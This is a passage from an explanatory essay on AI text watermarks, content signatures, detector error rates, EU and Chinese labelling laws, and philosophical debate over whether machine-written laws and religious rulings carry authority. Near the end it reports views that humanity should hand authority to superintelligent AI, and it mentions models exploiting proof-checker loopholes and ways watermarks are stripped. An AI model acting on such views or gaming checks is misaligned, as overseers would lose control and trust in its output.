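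Outsiders depend on the companies to detect these watermarks. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic's text detector is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers and schools. OpenAI gives access to its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Neither detector can recognise the other company's mark. Puccetti suggests a central service that would pass a submitted text to every participating company's detector, but the companies have not made the agreement this would require.

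### A signature on the file

Content credentials follow an open standard called C2PA, named after the coalition that wrote it. The software that makes a file attaches a small record called a *manifest*. According to OpenAI, it can include details such as the tool that created the file and the date. The manifest also holds a digital fingerprint of the file's contents, and the maker signs the whole record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the fingerprint from the file. If someone has altered the file, the new fingerprint won't match the one in the manifest.

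An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed record and refer to the earlier ones. The result resembles an isnad in which every transmitter leaves a signature that nobody else can forge.

The weakness of signed metadata is that it is attached to the file, not the words. A reader who copies a paragraph from a signed document into an email leaves the manifest behind. Anthropic notes that screenshots, re-saving and format conversion can strip it too. Paul's handwritten greeting had the same problem, since it could authenticate the original letter but not a copy. Puccetti therefore rates signatures as very hard to forge but easy to remove, the reverse of a robust watermark. Companies combine the two for images and sound, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes. The watermark helps when the metadata is lost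 by accident, but a forger can still delete the credential, edit the content and rely on the watermark to mislead people.

A valid signature doesn't show where the words came from, just as radiocarbon dating the papyrus of the Gospel of Jesus' Wife didn't show who wrote on it. Someone could write a fake medieval letter, ask Claude to turn it into an image, and receive a genuine credential showing that Claude had processed the file.

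Signatures may be more useful to institutions than to AI companies. If a court signed every judgment it issued, or the Vatican every papal speech, a missing signature would count as evidence against a document. The Vatican responded to the Burkina Faso video by pointing readers to the full list of Leo's speeches, and signatures would strengthen that kind of reply. Readers would still have to go back to the signed original.

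### Detectors and the arithmetic of accusation

Many texts carry neither a watermark nor a signature, but AI detectors can still be used on them. Some detectors, like the commercial tools Pangram and GPTZero, are trained on large collections of human and machine writing. Others, like Binoculars, measure how predictable a text is to a language model, on the theory that machine writing uses more predictable words than human writing. People can also ask a strong chatbot whether a machine wrote the text.

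Even a good detector can be wrong about a large share of the people it accuses. Suppose a teacher or editor checks 1,000 texts, and machines wrote 5 per cent of them. The detector catches 80 per cent of the machine texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human ones. It flags 40 of the 50 machine texts, and 9.5 of the 950 human texts on average. Of the roughly 50 accusations, about one in five is false. For a share *b* of machine texts, a detection rate *s* and a false-alarm rate *f*:

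Share of accusations that are wrong = (1 − b)f / (bs + (1 − b)f)

OpenAI's watermark detector has about the same detection and false-alarm rates on short passages. The share of accusations that are false depends heavily on *b*, the share of texts written by machines, which the person running the test usually doesn't know. If machines wrote half the texts, only about one accusation in 80 would be false. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1 per cent instead of 1, about one accusation in 43 in the original group would be false. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* describes even a 1 per cent rate as unlikely to be good enough for uses such as education.

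The newest tools do much better than that. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) used leading chatbots as detectors and found false-alarm rates near zero on 9,687 English documents trusted to be human-written. One of the models, Sol, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. False alarms were more common on newer texts, perhaps because people have begun to write more like chatbots, or because some of the newer texts labeled human were written with undisclosed AI help.

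Companies advertise even better figures. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram claims 99.98 per cent accuracy and GPTZero claims 99.76 per cent. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and gave Pangram the highest combined score, 0.982 out of 1. GPTZero scored 0.909, and Originality.ai scored 0.897 because it also flagged more human writing.

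Much of the difference comes from what counts as an AI text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked GPTZero and Pangram on college application essays from before ChatGPT. Both tools rarely labelled these essays "AI", but also counting "mixed" labels and less certain verdicts raised GPTZero's false alarms about tenfold. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found high false-alarm rates under some definitions of AI text, even for Pangram. So detectors are most reliable on text written entirely by a machine and least reliable on text written by people and machines together, as many sermons, briefs and bills now are.

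Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false flags on human writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran an open version of Pangram and Binoculars on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when every flag had to be a mistake. Both tools flagged the same page 5,278 times, about three pages in 1,000. That is close to the 5,422 expected by chance, so their mistakes were unrelated. For unrelated mistakes to coincide that often, at least one tool must have wrongly flagged several per cent of the pages.

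AI detectors can misclassify old, famous texts. Commercial tools have scored the *Preface to the Pavilion of Prince Teng*, written by the Chinese poet Wang Bo in 675, as more than 50 per cent AI, according to *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026). A likely reason is that classics appear so often in a model's training data that every word becomes predictable. Scripture would have the same problem. In 2025 a detector also flagged three years of fieldwork by a professor at Renmin University in Beijing as highly suspect. The 2026 paper recommends checking drafts and revision logs and questioning the writer in person instead of relying on a score.

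Some groups of writers may face more false accusations than others. In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven early detectors wrongly flagged more than half of 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers, probably because their simpler vocabulary looked predictable. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) raises a similar concern about autistic writers, but it used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 for a much older model. Neither study is strong evidence about current tools. But a detector with a low average error rate may still have a much higher one for a small group, and few companies report error rates by group.

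### What no test can get round

Detectors that lack a key face a mathematical limit. They can only use differences between the way people write and the way models write. Let *d* stand for the largest gap between the two, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Then for any test whatever:

Share of machine texts caught ≤ share of human texts wrongly flagged + d

If *d* is 0.3 for a short paragraph, a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human writing can catch at most 31 per cent of machine writing. Longer texts give more evidence and so a larger *d*, which is why detectors do well on whole essays. But if a model imitated people perfectly, *d* would be zero at any length. Current models are evidently far from that when they write in their ordinary style, since the new detectors work so well.

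A watermark avoids this limit because the key creates a difference that only its holder can detect. But an attacker who can get equally good wording elsewhere does not have to keep the marked words.

That somewhere else is often a model whose *weights*, the numbers that make it work, are public for anyone to download. Software adds watermarks like SynthID as it picks each word, so people who run the model on their own computers can leave that step out. Puccetti recommends building the mark into the weights instead, but users can retrain such models on small amounts of new data, which may weaken the mark. Cryptographers have designed marks that resist removal unless the attacker ruins the model's writing. Their proofs assume that the attacker knows less about good writing than the model does, since otherwise the attacker could train another model.

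### Labelling laws in December 2026

Companies adopted text watermarks in 2026 mainly because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August. Providers of generative AI must mark their output in a machine-readable and detectable form, using methods that are effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as is technically feasible. Systems already on the market had a few extra months to comply, and Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that this grace period ended on 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

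The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, written by independent experts, explains how to comply with transparency obligations. It has separate parts for providers and for the publishers who use their systems, and about 190 organisations have signed it, according to Anthropic. The drafters set a 200-token threshold because a watermark can harm the quality of very short text, according to a Euractiv report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The Watermarking Era*. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI generated content* also lists source code and machine translations as exempt, though Anthropic marks machine translations anyway.

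Publishers have a separate duty to put visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-written text about matters of public interest. Text that a person has reviewed and takes responsibility for is exempt from the visible label, but not from the provider's hidden mark. A newspaper could therefore lawfully print a reviewed editorial with no visible label, in which a regulator could still detect the hidden mark.

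China's rules are stricter about text, and CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, notes that they require visible labels as well as marking. Since 1 September 2025, services have had to put a notice on AI-written text and a hidden label in file metadata, and online platforms have had to look for the hidden label. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to offer a detection tool and embed information about origin in AI-made images, video and audio, but it does not cover text. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from January to August 2026. The United States has no federal requirement.

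A Californian court, church or council can't count on state law for help with a suspicious document. It may benefit from European law, because Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide, but OpenAI applies its watermark to ChatGPT by default only in the EU.

### What readers do with a label

In *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, Kovalchuk (2026) doubts that labels alone can make European democracies more resilient. Experiments on readers give some support for this doubt.

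In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published two experiments in which 4,976 people in the United States and Britain judged news headlines. People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. People seemed to assume the label meant that a machine had done everything without supervision.

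In a 2025 study, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The arguments moved people's views by nearly ten percentage points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far the arguments persuaded them.

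The two results may be compatible. Readers have little besides the source by which to judge a headline, but they can judge an argument by its reasons, which are the same whoever wrote them. If that is right, an AI label should matter most for texts that people accept on authority, such as a ruling or a creed. But neither experiment used such texts, and reading a headline in a survey is very different from seeking a ruling on whether a fast is valid.

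Readers who get used to seeing labels from honest publishers may also trust unlabelled text more than they should, because dishonest publishers will strip the labels.

### Beyond the question of origin

*The Washington Post* found a marker left by OpenAI's tools in web addresses in the "Make America Healthy Again" commission's report on children's health. The marker was good evidence that someone had used those tools to collect references, but it did not show which of the cited studies were invented. Reporters learned that only by looking for the studies. A human researcher could have invented the same references, and a test for AI would not have exposed them.

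A watermark also cannot show who is responsible for a text. Anthropic states that its watermark has no bearing on authorship, ownership or legal responsibility. If a judge signs an order that a clerk drafted with Perplexity, a detector may reveal the use of AI, but the parties still have to obey or appeal the order.

These tools don't measure whether a community should follow a text. Nazir Ayyad's objection to chatbot fatwas would apply equally to a fatwa with a valid signature proving that it came straight from the model. The Xeno Sutra already has a full public record of how it was made, which is what a perfect provenance system would supply. A Buddhist who reads that record will know where the sutra came from but will still have to decide whether to recite it.

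## Arguments over whether machine-written texts should carry authority

The most direct argument for following a machine-written text is that people would sometimes do better that way than by trusting themselves.

### Doing better than one's own judgement

In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz considers how anyone could justify subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate if people do what they already have reason to do more reliably by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. Someone who takes several medicines has a reason to avoid dangerous combinations, and will probably avoid them more reliably by following a pharmacist's instructions than by reading the labels. Raz thought the instructions should then replace the patient's own reasoning. The pharmacist has already considered the same dangers, so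 a patient who weighed them again would be counting them twice.

Little in Raz's theory of authority requires the authority to be human. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) lists his practical conditions. An authority must be able to communicate its directives, and people must be able to tell what the directives are without reconsidering the reasons for them. A chatbot that warns someone not to combine two drugs meets both conditions.

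The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's reasoning from action to belief. She argues that if an expert is more reliable than you on a subject, you should let the expert's view replace your own reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks some AI systems already qualify as authorities of this kind and sets out the case for deferring to them in the same way.

Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and a person gets 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average they will disagree on 34 questions, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. The person would average 80 by tossing a coin to settle each disagreement, compared with 90 by always deferring to the AI.

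But the person can still beat the AI by knowing when to overrule it. If they overrule it five times and are right in four, they score 93. Lange accordingly rejects full replacement and thinks people should add the AI's answer to their own reasons. By default they should defer strongly, but they should hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system.
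- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system probably didn't consider.

Lange also worries about how deferring to AI affects people over time. A good track record can make an AI look infallible, so users assume it has already taken into account whatever they know. It seldom hesitates or shows doubt as a struggling human expert might. Users who set aside their own reasons in favor of an unexplained answer also have nothing left to check it against. Some of this is out of date, since many models now write out their reasoning, though that reasoning may not show what produced the answer.

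The argument from better results also depends on a track record, which doesn't exist for religious doctrine. Raz required that people be able to know an authority is legitimate, which Placani (2021) explains as being able to form reliable beliefs about it. Researchers can score a chatbot on whether it reports the Hanafi school's position correctly, because books record that position, but they have no similar way to check whether the position is right.

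A deeper objection is that good decisions are not enough. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that people should also care how the powerful reached a decision and whether they had the authority to make it. A stranger who would run your finances better than you do has no right to start running them. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) describes a similar common complaint, that Raz's account seems to justify too much. Robert Wolff went further and claimed that all authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) sets his claim against Raz's theory.

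Raz replied with a second condition, which limits authority to matters where acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself. These probably include deciding which medicines to take together, but not choosing a husband or a religion. This answers much of the objection, but people can still argue about which matters qualify. The service conception therefore supports taking a machine's advice more than obeying its laws. Laws often settle what people who disagree will do together, and many of them care about having a say even if the result is a little worse.

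### Refusing a text because a machine wrote it

Some people would deny a machine-written text authority however good it was. Their most practical reason is that nobody can hold a model to account. A judge can be overturned on appeal, a mufti can lose a reputation, a legislator can lose an election, and each has to live among the people who followed the text. Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, seems to have accepted this in 2023, when he used ChatGPT to help write a bill on AI. Rabanos and Spaić quote the bill's disclaimer, which attributed any errors to the human authors rather than the model.

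The people who wrote Leviticus, and the legislators who passed many of the statutes still in force, are dead and can't be held to account. But rabbis, priests and courts answer for how they apply those texts today. A person who gets a private ruling from a chatbot may have nobody to answer for it, apart from a company whose terms of service probably disclaim responsibility.

Another reason for refusing machine-written texts authority is that a model cannot mean anything. Stanley Fish, a literary critic who also wrote on law, argued that readers can find meaning in marks on a page only if they presume that someone made them for a purpose. The legal scholars Larry Alexander and Saikrishna Prakash held that words have no meaning unless an author intended one. If they are right, a statute written by a model contains no rule for a judge to interpret.

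Rabanos and Spaić answer by separating several intentions that people tend to confuse. A councillor who prompts a chatbot for a bill intends to make law and to get a certain result, but has no intention behind the particular words. Human legislatures often lack that intention too. Rabanos and Spaić draw on Francesca Poggi, an Italian legal philosopher, who argues that legislators share an intention to follow a procedure and to treat whatever comes out of it as law, but need not agree on what the approved words mean. Karl Olivecrona, a Swedish philosopher, had left the lawmaker's will out of his account of law altogether. He thought that legal rules work as commands without a commander, because people respond to the label "law" that a procedure gives them.

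This answer works well for statutes, but less well for a sermon or a letter of spiritual advice, where the audience may care about what the author sincerely believes. A model may also come closer to meaning what it writes than Fish supposed. *Artificial Persons* (2026) finds no conceptual reason why an AI without feelings couldn't form judgements and restrain its actions in the light of a wide range of moral norms. The paper doesn't rely on any present system having this capacity in full, but it credits leading models with considerable competence of this kind. People who refuse to give machine-written texts authority because they think a machine can't understand norms may therefore lose that reason, as Nazir Ayyad could lose his if programs acquired the abilities he found missing.

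The objection that a machine lacks the office needed to issue an authoritative text doesn't depend on what models can do. Under American law, a chatbot can't enact a statute because no rule gives it the power to. Rabanos and Spaić note that legal authority always depends on such a rule, so a legal system could in principle give a machine that power, or could require that only agents with intentions make law. A state willing to amend its rules could therefore remove the objection easily. It is much harder to remove in a religion whose members believe that God set the conditions for office, since they have no procedure for changing them.

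### Adoption by someone responsible

One compromise is to let a machine draft a text but give the text authority only when a responsible person or body adopts it. Most institutions work this way. ChatGPT's water-meter rule in Porto Alegre had the same force as any other law once it was enacted, Jordan's al-Sharif lets muftis use AI if the final fatwa is theirs, and the EU exempts text from its visible-label duty if someone has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it. Adoption also answers the complaint about accountability, because the person who signs can be sued, disciplined or voted out.

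The weakness of a signature is that an official can sign without reading. Such a signature still identifies who will answer for the text and which version is binding, as the mistaken Medicare bill showed. But a signature can also be evidence that someone competent examined the text and thought it right, and it loses that value if nobody did. How much this matters depends on what readers need from the text. Drivers mostly need one speed limit that everybody follows, even if the council chose it carelessly, but someone who asks a mufti whether illness excuses a fast needs the mufti to have thought about the illness.

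Defenders of adoption can fairly reply that legislators have never read everything they pass. They rely on committees, staff and opponents with a motive to find fault, so a legislature can read a text collectively without every member reading all of it. The reply holds as long as at least one of these readers reads closely and can stop a bad draft. A machine adds to the number of drafts and may also make each one look finished, so that readers expect no mistakes. Lange similarly fears that users will come to think an AI infallible.

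An institution could measure how closely its reviewers read by planting errors in their drafts, of the kind a model might make, and afterwards removing any that get through. If the reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors in a month, their approval is good evidence that a draft is accurate. If they catch five, they are probably missing most of the real errors too. The number of drafts they reject is a much weaker measure, because a low number could mean good drafts or inattentive readers.

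### Checking the content

Human review would matter much less if readers could verify a text themselves, whoever wrote it. Mathematics comes closest. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by a model it had not released. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error, such as a plus where there should be a minus, had broken an argument in one, and the other two depended on a construction from it.

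About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so exactly that a computer can check it. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code. In Lean, a mathematician or a model writes out the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof. A small core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms (the basic assumptions of mathematics) and results already proved. The check is the same whether a professor, a student or a model wrote the proof.

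The kernel checks that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it is the statement the reader cares about. If someone defines a "prime" as any odd number and proves that there are infinitely many "primes", the kernel will accept the proof, even though it shows only that there are infinitely many odd numbers. A theorem can also be empty, if it assumes something that is never true, or it can depend on an extra axiom that the author slipped in. People have to look for these problems by reading the definitions, the statement and the list of assumptions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

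Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, recommends some tests to run before relying on AI-written code. It noted in November that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release. Sceptics also point out that Lean's kernel has had a bug that undermined its guarantee, and that models may learn to exploit such loopholes. These concerns justify running the tests more than they justify ignoring the code.

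A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon quotes Xena's count of what the code covers. Of the 290 results with Lean code, around 38, or about one in eight, have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, and the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have thought so.

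Mathematicians have to read the rest of the release. The mathematicians who advise OpenAI called it "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

Most law and doctrine has nothing like the kernel that checks mathematical proofs, because a checker needs the kind of agreement that mathematicians have and lawyers and believers mostly lack.

| What a checker needs | Mathematics | A tax law | A religious doctrine |
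|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed starting points | Axioms | Existing law, which courts can reinterpret | Scripture, which schools read differently |
| Exact terms | Formal definitions | Exact for rates and dates, vague for words like "reasonable" | Often symbolic or disputed |
| Fixed rules of inference | Formal logic | Arithmetic, but also analogy and judgement | Each school's own methods |
| What a pass would show | The theorem follows from the axioms | The sums and cross-references work | The text agrees with a chosen set of passages |

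A law also isn't true or false in the way a theorem is. A computer might confirm that a tax bill leaves no gap between its bands, but the top rate is 45 per cent only because a legislature chose it. Perhaps the nearest religious equivalent to the computer's check is the Buddha's test in the *Long Discourses*, which compares a new teaching with the accepted discourses. It can catch a contradiction, but it assumes that the accepted discourses are right.

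Supporters of checking can reply that partial checks are still useful. Software can find citations to nonexistent cases or a zoning district that the city doesn't have, and nobody needs to know who made the mistake. But people who accept a text only after checking it have been persuaded, and Friedman distinguished persuasion from authority. Few mathematicians will trace a long formal proof line by line, so in practice they defer to the kernel because it has a very good record on a narrow task.

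### Whose advice people follow

Ordinary readers mostly can't check legal advice, so it helps to know whom they trust. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2024) compared advice from lawyers with advice from a language model. Robbie (2025) reports that the study had 288 participants and three experiments. In the first two, participants said how willing they would be to act on each piece of advice. In the third, they were asked to tell the lawyers' advice from the model's.

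In a summary on the technology site Stuff, the researchers say that people who didn't know the source were more willing to rely on ChatGPT's advice than on a lawyer's. People who did know were about equally willing to follow either. In the third experiment, participants were only slightly able to tell the two apart. ChatGPT used more complex language, while the lawyers wrote more simply and at greater length, which may partly explain why readers preferred ChatGPT's advice.

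These were ratings of willingness in an experiment, and people with a real eviction notice might be more cautious. Artificial Lawyer's *General Public Don't (Yet) Want Legal AI On Its Own* (2025) describes a survey in which respondents said they would need a 57 per cent discount to choose a legal AI system over a human lawyer. Someone who would pay a lawyer £1,000 would pay about £430 for the AI. The two findings may not conflict, since a client pays a lawyer for more than the advice itself, including someone to complain to or sue. People may also distrust AI advice in general but warm to it when they read it.

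In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a person or a model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 per cent of the time, and overall they were no more likely to agree with one source than the other. If readers of fatwas and sermons respond similarly, style alone will not put them off a machine's text, and labelling it honestly may do little to stop them relying on it.

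### When use settles the question

If enough people follow machine-written texts, those texts may acquire authority before anyone has decided that they should. Political philosophers distinguish *de facto* authority, which people in fact accept, from authority that people ought to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that subjects generally obey a *de facto* authority because many of them, or an important group such as officials, think it ought to be accepted. *De facto* authority therefore generally depends on a belief that can be wrong.

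Rabanos and Spaić are fairly relaxed about machine-written texts carrying authority. They argue that a text may count as law simply because a community uses it as law. They imagine a tribe that finds a book of rules, adopts it at a meeting and lives by it. A member then discovers that a thousand cats wrote the text by walking over typewriters in the forest, and that a man collected whatever came out as sensible sentences. The member runs home shouting that the tribe has no law. Rabanos and Spaić think this is a mistake, because the chief has been settling disputes by the book and children have been learning from it.

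The story is persuasive about whether the book is law, but it shows less than it seems to about the effect of use alone. The tribe adopted the book at a meeting and could drop it at another, but nobody holds such meetings about chatbots. If millions of Muslims ask the same few models about fasting, the models' answers could become common practice, and later scholars might find themselves ruling on a custom that no scholar had started. The *Brahma's Net Sutra* and some rules in the False Decretals gained authority through use in much the same way. Those communities had centuries to discard what didn't work, as church courts did with the 72 witnesses, while a model update can change the answers overnight.

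Expecting machines to take over may also discourage people from deciding whether they should. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this expectation the "silent consensus" of the AI industry. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. In *The Silent Consensus*, a version of the lecture that gives his personal views, Ball (2026) asks how people can keep control of their institutions. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes someone building AI at a large company who didn't want permanent rule by an AI but saw no other option. That is a prediction, and predicting that people will obey something, even accurately, gives them no reason to obey it.

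### The dispute among company leaders

The argument became public in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She describes reasoning close to Zagzebski's, that if AI proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, insisting on human control would be irrational and perhaps wrong. Supporters compare handing over such decisions with giving up driving once autonomous cars are safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also argued for keeping people in charge of the future.

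Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question with old arguments about autocracy. Even if a central ruler could decide more efficiently, he wrote, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for that efficiency. Axios stood by its report. According to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei also accused rival executives of adopting slogans about human control without much changing what they build, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed.

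The leaders' stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. Mills quotes Amodei as favouring AI decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but also as saying that people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions. Raz's second condition makes the same distinction, but none of the leaders has given a general rule for which decisions people should keep.

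Amodei distinguishes an AI that governs society from one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Drafting a law is hard to place in either category. Ramiro Rosário set ChatGPT a task when he asked it for a bill about stolen water meters, and the council could still reject the bill. But ChatGPT proposed the 30-day deadline and the waiver of water bills, and the city's water department now has to follow both.
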